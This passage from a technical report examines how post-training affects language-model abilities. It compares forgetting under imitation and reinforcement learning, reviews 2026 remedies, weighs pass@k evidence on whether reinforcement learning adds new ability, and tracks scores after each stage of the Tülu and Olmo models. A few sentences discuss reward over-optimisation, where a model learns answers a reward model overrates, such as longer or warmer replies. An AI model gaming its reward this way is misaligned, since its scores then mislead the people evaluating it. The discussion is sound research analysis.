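Supervised fine-tuning may cause more of the drop in scores than reinforcement learning does. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems. Some copies were fine-tuned to imitate written solutions, while others were trained by reinforcement learning, writing their own solutions and receiving a reward when the final answer was correct. Imitation lowered scores on six general tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, whether the copies saw one solution per problem or about 23. Reinforcement learning left the scores almost unchanged.

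Chen, Razin and colleagues found an even larger difference in models that their developers had already post-trained. They trained each model on one task and tested it on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. For imitation, they used correct answers from a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Model and training task | Gain on task, imitation | Gain on task, reinforcement | Loss elsewhere, imitation | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement |
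|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 18.4 | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 14.6 | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 60.4 | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 17.0 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The average includes safety tests, so the losses are not purely losses of ability. A model trained by imitation can also forget a lot because its weights change too fast. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested this by cutting the learning rate to a tenth. The model forgot less, but it never learned the target task as well, even with five times as many passes through the data.

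One explanation is that reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives. Suppose a model is asked how many flies a frog eats in a week at 12 a day. It answers correctly in one line 50 percent of the time, correctly with a long explanation 10 percent of the time, and wrongly the other 40 percent. A reward for correctness can remove the wrong answers and leave the rest in proportion, so that the model answers in one line 83 percent of the time and at length 17 percent. If the model instead learns to imitate examples that all contain long explanations, it must move almost all its probability to a style it rarely used. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.51 in the first case and 2.30 in the second, though both resulting models get every answer right.

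Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this for rewards that are either 0 or 1. Under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges on the fully correct model that is closest to the starting one. Their own language models, trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, still forgot little. In the digit experiment, they worked out which correct labels would move the model least and trained a model to imitate them. That model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. The forgetting therefore comes from training on answers that are far from what the model would have produced, not from imitation itself.

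Chen, Razin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by removing parts of the method. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. With a simpler reinforcement-learning algorithm, models learned less but also forgot little in most cases. Training a model to imitate its own correct answers helped little when all of the answers were generated before training began. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of the forgetting, and it takes less compute than generating new answers at every step.

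The two groups disagree about what causes forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues report that KL divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. They instead emphasise a difference between the objectives of imitation and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that both reduce a KL divergence between the model and a target, but imitation samples from the target while reinforcement learning samples from the model.

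Chen, Razin and colleagues used bell curves to simulate whether imitation or reinforcement learning forgets more. When one curve had to cover both old knowledge and the new task, imitation forgot slightly less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old knowledge compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. Many researchers would have expected imitation to do better, because it has to spread its probability over every example and so might keep more of the old behaviour. But when the model had a separate curve for each, imitation lost 0.12, while reinforcement learning lost almost nothing because it moved only the curve for the new task. The version with separate curves is probably closer to a real language model, which can do many things, though two bell curves are still a very rough approximation.

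These results do not show that human-feedback training is equally harmless, because all three groups used automatic checks as the reward in their language-model experiments. InstructGPT also learned from its own samples, and its scores fell. Lin and colleagues used a method close to the one Chen, Razin and colleagues found nearly harmless, since both train on fresh samples from the current model, but translation and reading scores kept falling.

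The type of reward may explain this. A correctness check gives no further reward for changing an arithmetic answer that is already correct. A reward model can nearly always score a longer, warmer or more cautious answer slightly higher, so training keeps changing the model's answers. These experiments didn't compare the two types of reward on the same model, so this remains a hypothesis.

### Remedies from 2026

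Several newer methods try to make supervised fine-tuning less destructive. In gradient projection, the developer computes two weight changes at each training step, one that would help the new task and one that would help a set of general examples. Where the two conflict, the method removes the conflicting part. Another option, which takes less compute, is to select the general examples more carefully.

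Chen, Zhu and Wang compared such methods with simply mixing general examples into the training data. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-7B after training on school mathematics.

| Method | School mathematics | Average of 44 general tests |
|---|---|---|
| General examples mixed in | 71.4 | 66.8 |
| Selected general examples (SMART) | 72.5 | 67.6 |
| Gradient projection (DiFT) | 72.8 | 67.7 |
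| Penalty on lost leads (AEGIS) | 73.9 | 68.3 |
| Merging with the base model (KnOTS) | 62.9 | 62.8 |

The improvements over plain mixing are small. Chen, Zhu and Wang report that the variance between repeated runs stayed below 0.03, where 1 is a perfect score, but that bound is too loose to establish a gain of about a point from one row of results. The full results are more informative because they cover three models and 14 training tasks. AEGIS beat plain mixing on the general tests in all 42 combinations, using about 1.3 times as much computation. Gradient projection beat plain mixing in 21, lost in 19 and tied in two, so its advantage on school mathematics probably doesn't generalise.

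Merging did badly here, although Lin and colleagues had found that averaging worked better than mixing in old data. The two results don't directly conflict, because the merged model here was trained without any general examples and its merging method was more elaborate than a plain average. Together, though, they suggest that averaging replaces general data less reliably than the OpenLLaMA results alone would indicate.

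Bansal and colleagues combined imitation with reinforcement learning by applying the average of two updates at each step, one computed from written solutions and the other from the model's own attempts. This preserved the general test scores, while every recipe with a separate supervised stage lowered them by 5 to 8 points. However, the combined model was less accurate on its first attempt at a mathematics problem than models trained by either method alone.

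### Which losses should fade with scale

Larger models should lose fewer points from misinterpreting tasks, provided the prompt is clear. On DROP, worked examples fully removed the drop in score from supervised fine-tuning only in the two larger models. Without examples, the drop grew with model size. Even a more capable model can't infer the required answer format if the prompt doesn't indicate it.

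Interference should ease somewhat in larger models, because they have more room to represent features in separate directions, and the theory predicts that features merge mainly where room is short. InstructGPT's scores on SQuADv2 fit this prediction. With worked examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score by 12.2 points in the smallest model, 8.4 in the middle one and 3.9 in the largest. But the drops on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a sensible continuation, were 3.4, 2.0 and 5.0 points, with no such trend. Larger models probably also represent more features, and narrow training data favors merging some of them in a model of any size. The 2025 and 2026 experiments on forgetting used models of at most 9 billion parameters, so they don't show how much interference shrinks in the largest models.

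There is little reason to expect larger language models to over-optimise the reward less. Over-optimisation depends on how good the reward model is compared with the language model it trains, and a stronger language model may be better at finding answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI used the same size reward model for every version of InstructGPT, so over-optimisation could explain why the largest version's scores fell most when fine-tuning didn't include pretraining text. However, three model sizes are too few to rule out other explanations.

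## How much ability does post-training add, and was it already in the base model?

Training a language model to reason at length has raised its scores on mathematics and science tests about as much as ten times more pretraining would. A gain of that size could hide a large alignment tax. Researchers disagree about how much of the gain is new ability, because reasoning models also write much longer answers, and small base models can often solve the same problems given enough attempts.

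### The size of the gain

OpenAI introduced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to work through a problem in writing before answering, and it did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, 2025) expressed the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

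Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models against their pretraining compute. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute. Suppose GPT-4o scores 50 percent and o1 scores 70. If the curve reaches 70 percent at ten times GPT-4o's compute, the gain is tenfold.

On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9. Estimates for two mathematics tests and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models were broadly similar, with a central value around 10 and a range from 1 to 100. The reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent to these models' training compute.

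These estimates are rough. Epoch AI had few data points for its curves and had to guess which earlier model each reasoning model was built from. It also ignored improvements in pretraining methods, so the true gain could be larger. The gain also varies by test. About 10 percent of Epoch AI's benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. Two that barely improved were GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and developers need such answers for reinforcement learning, so the average gain on benchmarks probably overstates the gain on ordinary work.

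Progress over time shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that three of four measures of progress jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose two to three times as fast as before. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone undetected.

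OpenAI's GPT-5 is an example of post-training substituting for some pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still got a better model for tasks such as coding and search. In Epoch AI's illustration, which uses round numbers, GPT-4.5 might have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give similar performance after only $20 million of pretraining.

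Epoch AI says OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because post-training a larger model takes more time and experiments, good training tasks were scarce, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Instead, OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. The saving covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising. The tenfold figure also appears to repeat Epoch AI's earlier estimate, so GPT-5 fits that estimate but adds little independent evidence for it.

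### Models with similar pretraining

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of post-training is to compare models that share a base model. Companies rarely disclose which models do, but pretraining loss is a partial substitute. It measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text, so lower is better, and reinforcement learning doesn't affect it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that laboratories use them to help set common limits on development. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss alone is a poor basis for such limits because it misses what reinforcement learning adds.

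The table gives the OpenAI figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. The loss values are approximate, and the last column is an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 with no visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 had the best base model of the four as measured by loss, but its index was 12 points below o3's. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index values were 130, 133 and 140.

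This is good evidence that something other than better text prediction produced the gains. But it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of the rest of post-training or of the longer answers that reasoning models write. Loss is also an imperfect check on whether two models had the same pretraining because, as oaoage notes, it can change with how a company arranges training or formats the evaluation.

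Kaplan also claims, more broadly, that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because algorithmic progress also includes better pretraining methods.

Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone therefore drove 18 months of improvement. The matching losses of GPT-4o and o1 fit this account. The case for o3 is less clear, since its loss is slightly lower and Epoch AI thought it very possible that o3 came from a later model, GPT-4.1. The table has no figure for GPT-5. Kourabi and Patel credit larger pretraining runs, however, with significant gains at Anthropic, xAI and especially Google, and estimate that Google's post-training of Gemini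 2.5 Pro took less than 5 percent as much compute as its pretraining.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares open base and post-trained models, using existing scores for about 5,000 models and new tests of about 2,000 more. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2 percent of post-trained models exceed. Base models already scored close to this level on MMLU-Pro, which tests academic knowledge, but far below it on the hardest competition problems in the MATH benchmark and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

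Comparing ordinary base models with the best post-trained ones exaggerates the benefit of post-training. But the MMLU-Pro comparison has the same bias and showed only a small gap, so the bias can't explain why the gap in mathematics is so much larger. Zhang and colleagues also found that boundaries fitted to older models still held for newer ones on four of six tests, including MMLU-Pro, while newer models kept surpassing the old boundary in mathematics. Better post-training or more mathematical text in pretraining could have caused this improvement in mathematics, since the study held only the amount of compute fixed.

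### Longer answers

A reasoning model usually uses more computation per question than its predecessor because it writes more before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking can be turned on or off, which makes it possible to estimate how much this matters. Epoch AI compared both settings with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed roughly half of the compute-equivalent gain to training and half to longer thinking. However, even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one, so some of the gain credited to training also came from longer output.

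In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues that longer answers account for most of the gain. He compares the two Claude models at equal length. The newer model's score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, so he can estimate its score at the length of the older model's answers. He finds a modest gain at equal length and a much larger one from answers about 30 times as long. As a hypothetical example, suppose the older model scores 40 percent, and the newer one scores 48 percent at the same length and 72 percent when it writes 30 times as much. Training then improved the score by 8 points at a fixed length, and the extra tokens added 24.

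Ord then asks how much a model gains from additional reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included charts of its score on AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times more computation when it answered raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same improvement, so it takes 10,000 times more training to match 100 times more computation at use. The chart readings imply a number closer to 4,000. A later chart, on which the score rose from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in training, implies about 7,000. Extra training is the less efficient option under all three estimates.

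Companies could afford such inefficient training because they initially did so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the combined total. Once the two are equal, as they appeared to be for xAI's model Grok 4 in a chart from the company, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expects further gains to depend mostly on longer answers, which cost money every time the model runs.

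Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this argument, that longer thinking often looks cheaper where a model can already solve a task that way, but disputes how lasting the cost is. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27 percent in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. After allowing for its higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by very roughly five to ten times a year, but cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to look better on benchmarks than they are.

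Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold estimate weakly supported. OpenAI removed the absolute compute values from the original o1 charts, there are few data points, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one study of smaller models, an improved reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of the standard one. This is a strong objection to using Ord's estimate for forecasts. It is a weaker objection to his account of the gains up to 2025, which relies mainly on comparing models at equal length.

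Still, it doesn't follow that most of the ability was there before training. A model has to learn to use a long answer productively, for example by checking its work or trying another method when one fails. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning lets a model do some tasks that the earlier model could not do however much computation it used to answer, largely by teaching it to work usefully for longer. If so, the points Ord credits to length also depend on training. To separate the two, researchers need to give the earlier model a similar amount of computation and see how well it does. Many have done this by giving it more attempts.

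### Measuring ability over many attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is the model's average accuracy on a single attempt, while pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts succeeds. Researchers usually sample n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate for that problem is

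1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k answers drawn at random from the n would all be wrong. If 2 of 256 answers are correct, for example, the estimate of pass@16 is 12 percent. Averaging over all the problems gives the score for the test.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. The following invented test has 60 easier problems and 40 hard ones.

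| Invented test | Base, one attempt | Trained, one attempt | Base, 256 attempts | Trained, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easier problems | 30% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 40 hard problems | 1% | 0.1% | 92% | 23% |
| Whole test | 18% | 48% | 97% | 69% |

Training made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. It also made rare successes on the hard problems ten times rarer, which hardly affects the average for one attempt but greatly lowers the chance of solving such a problem in 256 attempts. The trained model is better for anyone who asks once, but it can realistically solve fewer problems over many attempts.

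### When base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In one experiment, they gave Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, verifiable-reward training on 2,000 competition mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They then tested it on 821 other problems from that collection.

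| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

This training had an alignment tax of −18.1 points at one attempt and +5.2 points at 256. With 256 attempts, the model solved about 43 fewer problems than it had before the training.

Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in models that other groups had trained, with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and visual mathematics as well as text problems. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the models they started from caught up and usually overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of 50 programming problems, the starting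 model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer without solving the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 percent chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any working, and the curves looked similar on the remaining 18. They also read the working for the hardest problems that the base model had solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one answer had valid reasoning.

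That check isn't perfect. One of the two AIME answers that they print as examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic errors. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. Its method is sound, but it reached the correct answer, 73, partly by luck because the errors cancel out. Lucky successes are less likely in the programming results, because incorrect code will rarely pass a full set of tests.

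Stronger support comes from a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained to imitate reasoning written by its much larger model R1. The smaller model scored clearly higher than its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve, and ordinary reinforcement learning didn't widen that range in these tests.

The evidence that training narrows this range is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen it. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on Omni-MATH, pass@256 was between 67.0 and 69.7 percent, against 69.1 for the base model. Three of the six matched the base model or scored slightly higher. A difference of a point or less is too small to count as a loss of ability. One of the six results is identical to the 150-step row in the table, which suggests the clear loss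 came only with longer training.

### Attempts to extend the range

Standard reinforcement learning has a simple reason to struggle with problems beyond a model's reach. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples a group of answers to each problem and scores each answer relative to the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, every reward and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 92 percent of groups of eight will contain no correct answer.

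Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this obstacle. They had each model attempt every training problem 256 times to find the ones it could barely solve or could not solve at all. They then picked 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, had a teacher model write structured solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions before starting reinforcement learning. They repeated this cycle three times.

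Curriculum training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, across five models and three mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had failed on 538 problems in total. The curriculum-trained versions solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

This shows that training can extend the range, but not that reinforcement learning can do so by itself. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model extends the range. Cai and colleagues compared the starting model, ordinary reinforcement learning and their full method. Also testing a version with only the teacher's solutions would have helped separate the effect of those solutions from that of reinforcement learning.

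Some of the starting scores also look too low. A model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason got only 15.2 percent on MATH500 at the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 49.8. A reasoning model would score low if it often reached its output limit before stating an answer, though Cai and colleagues don't identify that as the cause. If it was, the starting models may already have been able to solve some of the 226 problems.

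The average of −0.5 for ordinary reinforcement learning also combines large gains and losses. The training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2 to 36.7 percent, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's on MATH500 from 73.6 to 55.4 percent. Whether training widens or narrows the range of problems a model can solve evidently depends on the model.

The length of training may also matter. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, as showing that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. In the Omni-MATH experiment, longer training had the opposite effect. Control may explain the difference, but when Yue and colleagues tried a KL penalty, a common form of control, it lowered pass@128 further.

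Chess makes it easier to see what reinforcement learning changes, because a program can list all the legal moves and check which is best. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of play, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move was correct. Pass@1 kept rising with more reinforcement learning. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16.

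If reinforcement learning only sharpened the model's existing preferences, each new probability would be the old one raised to a common power and rescaled, so the ranking of moves would never change. With a power of 2, moves with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent would end up at about 78, 20 and 2 percent. Shen and colleagues found some sharpening on average, but this rule fitted only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5 percent into the top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved.

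Both sides of the dispute could cite this result. A user who asks once would rarely see a move with a probability of 4 percent, so when post-training makes that move more likely, it looks like a new ability. But the base model would already produce the move about once in 25 attempts, so by the pass@256 standard it had the ability before post-training.

Shen and colleagues also estimated the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. Starting reinforcement learning early from a weak pretrained model worked poorly, and lower pretraining loss reliably predicted better performance after reinforcement learning. A smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model gave consistent results. The best share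 of compute for reinforcement learning can therefore grow even where its results still depend heavily on pretraining.

### Small models and long-open theorems

In 2026, frontier AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Those proofs can't have been in the pretraining text, so the systems did more than recall them, but we can't tell from this which part of training made the proofs possible. Pretraining may have supplied the necessary ideas and techniques, and post-training may have made the model reliable enough to combine them. Alternatively, reinforcement learning may have taught methods that the base model would almost never have used.

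The experiments on small models don't establish a ceiling for reinforcement learning in general. Most of the models that Yue, Cai and colleagues tested had 7 billion or 8 billion parameters, and they answered competition problems in one go. Frontier developers have used far more reinforcement learning, and Ord estimated that its scale had grown about a millionfold by November 2025. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or training that lets a model respond to feedback over many turns, might get past the limit they found. Their results are good evidence about a common training recipe at small scale, and a reason to run the same test on a larger system before crediting its ability to reinforcement learning.

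The distinction between existing and new ability also becomes less useful for very long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a base model gets each one right 99 percent of the time. It will complete the whole proof about once in 23,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99.9 percent, the model succeeds in 37 percent of attempts. By any practical test, the trained model can then prove something that the base model can't, even though no single step is new.

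The opposite mistake is to set k so high that the test becomes meaningless. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a base model would write any proof if given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and typically stop at between 128 and 1,024 attempts, depending on the test, which is reasonable for school competition problems. It is hard to say what number would be fair for a research proof.

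### What a gain from elicitation is worth

For most users, it makes little difference whether post-training creates an ability or elicits one the base model already had. They ask a question once and need that answer to be right. A base model that succeeds once in 100 attempts is of little use to them, because they would have to pay for all 100 and then work out which answer to trust. On Omni-MATH, training nearly tripled the chance that the first answer was correct, which is a real improvement even if the base model could solve the same problems with enough attempts.

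The distinction matters more when a program can check the answers. A software company with good tests, or a mathematician with a proof checker, can run a model hundreds of times and keep whatever passes. A lower pass@256 makes the model less useful to them, and ordinary accuracy scores don't measure that.

A higher pass@1 shows that the released model performs better, which is enough to remove a developer's commercial reason to avoid post-training. It is weaker evidence that the model gained abilities, because part of the rise may come from using existing ones more reliably. It also doesn't rule out that training removed some abilities. If post-training mostly elicits what the model learned in pretraining, developers can't expect to keep improving a fixed base model indefinitely, and would eventually need better pretraining or a stronger model for it to learn from.

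## Do the gains come from human feedback or from other kinds of training?

To work out how much each stage of post-training contributes, researchers need scores from between the stages. Most companies don't publish these, but a few open projects do. Their scores show large gains from both preference tuning and verifiable-reward training. People supplied few of the preferences used in that tuning, however, so the gains are not clearly a reversal of OpenAI's 2022 result on human feedback.

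### Scores after each stage

The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, has documented two families of models in unusual detail. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then verifiable-reward training. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same order on models they had pretrained themselves. The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which answers without first reasoning at length.

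| Ability (test) | Tülu, supervised | Tülu, then preference | Tülu, then verifiable | Olmo, supervised | Olmo, then preference | Olmo, then verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| Code (HumanEval+) | 81.4 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
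| Chat preference (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 score is the share of answers that a judging language model prefers to a reference model's, adjusted for length. The other rows show the percentage of tasks done correctly. The two projects ran the tests differently, so scores can be meaningfully compared only within a model family.

Preference tuning raised the chat score most, by 21.1 points for Tülu and 27.5 for Olmo. It also produced most of the gain on MATH and raised knowledge scores by about 3 points. Verifiable-reward training then added 1.7 points on MATH for Tülu and 6.8 for Olmo, and slightly improved instruction following. But it lowered Olmo's chat score by 9.9 points, even though this last stage included chat prompts with responses graded by a language model. The scores begin after supervised fine-tuning, so they don't measure that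 stage's gains or losses.

Olmo was already close to a perfect score on MATH before the last stage, so its gain there understates what that stage did. On the harder 2025 AIME, Olmo scored 8.2 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 23.3 after preference tuning and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. Tülu's last stage was much narrower. Its automatic checks covered grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and following precise instructions, and scores on other tests barely changed.

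The pattern also varies with model size. In the largest Tülu, with 405 billion parameters, preference tuning lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and verifiable-reward training then raised it to 67.3. The smallest Tülu's coding score may have dropped without a loss of skill. It is measured by pass@10, which can fall when a model's ten attempts become more alike, even if its first attempt is as good as before.

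On DROP, one of the reading tests that showed the tax in InstructGPT, preference tuning lowered the 70-billion-parameter Tülu model's score by 3.1 points but raised the 8-billion-parameter model's by 1.2. Such tuning can therefore still reduce DROP scores, though this loss is smaller than the 7.5 points that the largest InstructGPT model lost when trained without pretraining text mixed in.

Training on checkable answers can also lower a model's scores on some tests. Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300. Its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and its score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Preference tuning had earlier raised its AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6, but that score fell to 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and to 69.1 after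 2,300, erasing the entire gain.

### Preferences without people

Human-feedback training, as the term is used here, needs people to compare answers. Lambert and colleagues instead used a language model as the judge. For their reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues paired answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model from Alibaba, with answers from its 0.6-billion-parameter version, and labelled the larger model's answers as preferred without comparing them. For Olmo Instruct, they added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

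In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo averaged 70.3 percent on ten tests after supervised fine-tuning. Further training to imitate the larger Qwen's answers lowered the average to 64.5 percent. Preference tuning on pairs of answers from the larger and smaller Qwens raised the average to 72.9 percent.

The contrast between the answers evidently mattered more than the quality of the preferred one. For example, if two models set out the word problem about how many flies a frog eats in a week at 12 a day in the same way, but only the larger one reaches 84, a model trained on that pair learns mostly about multiplication, not style. About a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning models' pairs concerned mathematics or code, so many of the pairs contained this kind of information. The subject of the prompts can't be the whole explanation, though, because adding more coding prompts lowered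 coding scores in experiments for Olmo Instruct.

Ettinger and colleagues also tested the two later stages separately and together, again on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

| Average of ten tests | Without preference tuning | With preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without verifiable-reward training | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| With verifiable-reward training | 71.9 | 74.1 |

Preference tuning added 2.6 points on its own and 2.2 when reinforcement learning followed. Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points on its own and 1.4 after preference tuning. The gains from the two stages seem mostly separate, though each combination had only one run and none of the ten tests measures chat preference. Preference tuning also raised pass@k on the AIME at up to 32 attempts, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that learning from a stronger model can widen the range of problems a model solves.

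This is good evidence that preference tuning can improve reasoning, but almost no evidence about human feedback, because the useful information came from other language models.

### Newer open recipes

Reports from 2026 also credit preference tuning with large gains. In *EngGPT2* (2026), supervised fine-tuning raised the score on the 2026 AIME from 47 to 53 percent, and APO, a variant of preference tuning, then raised it to 70 percent. The score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, barely changed during supervised fine-tuning, then rose from 50.7 to 57.3 with APO.

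*Apertus 1.5* (2026) applies reinforcement learning before preference tuning and ends with a stage that aligns the model with a charter. Every stage raised the overall average, from 47.3 to 55.0 percent in total for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 52.2 to 61.2 percent for the 70-billion-parameter model. On held-out tests, the gains were less than half as large, at 3.5 and 3.2 points. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a training recipe that suits the tests its developers tracked.

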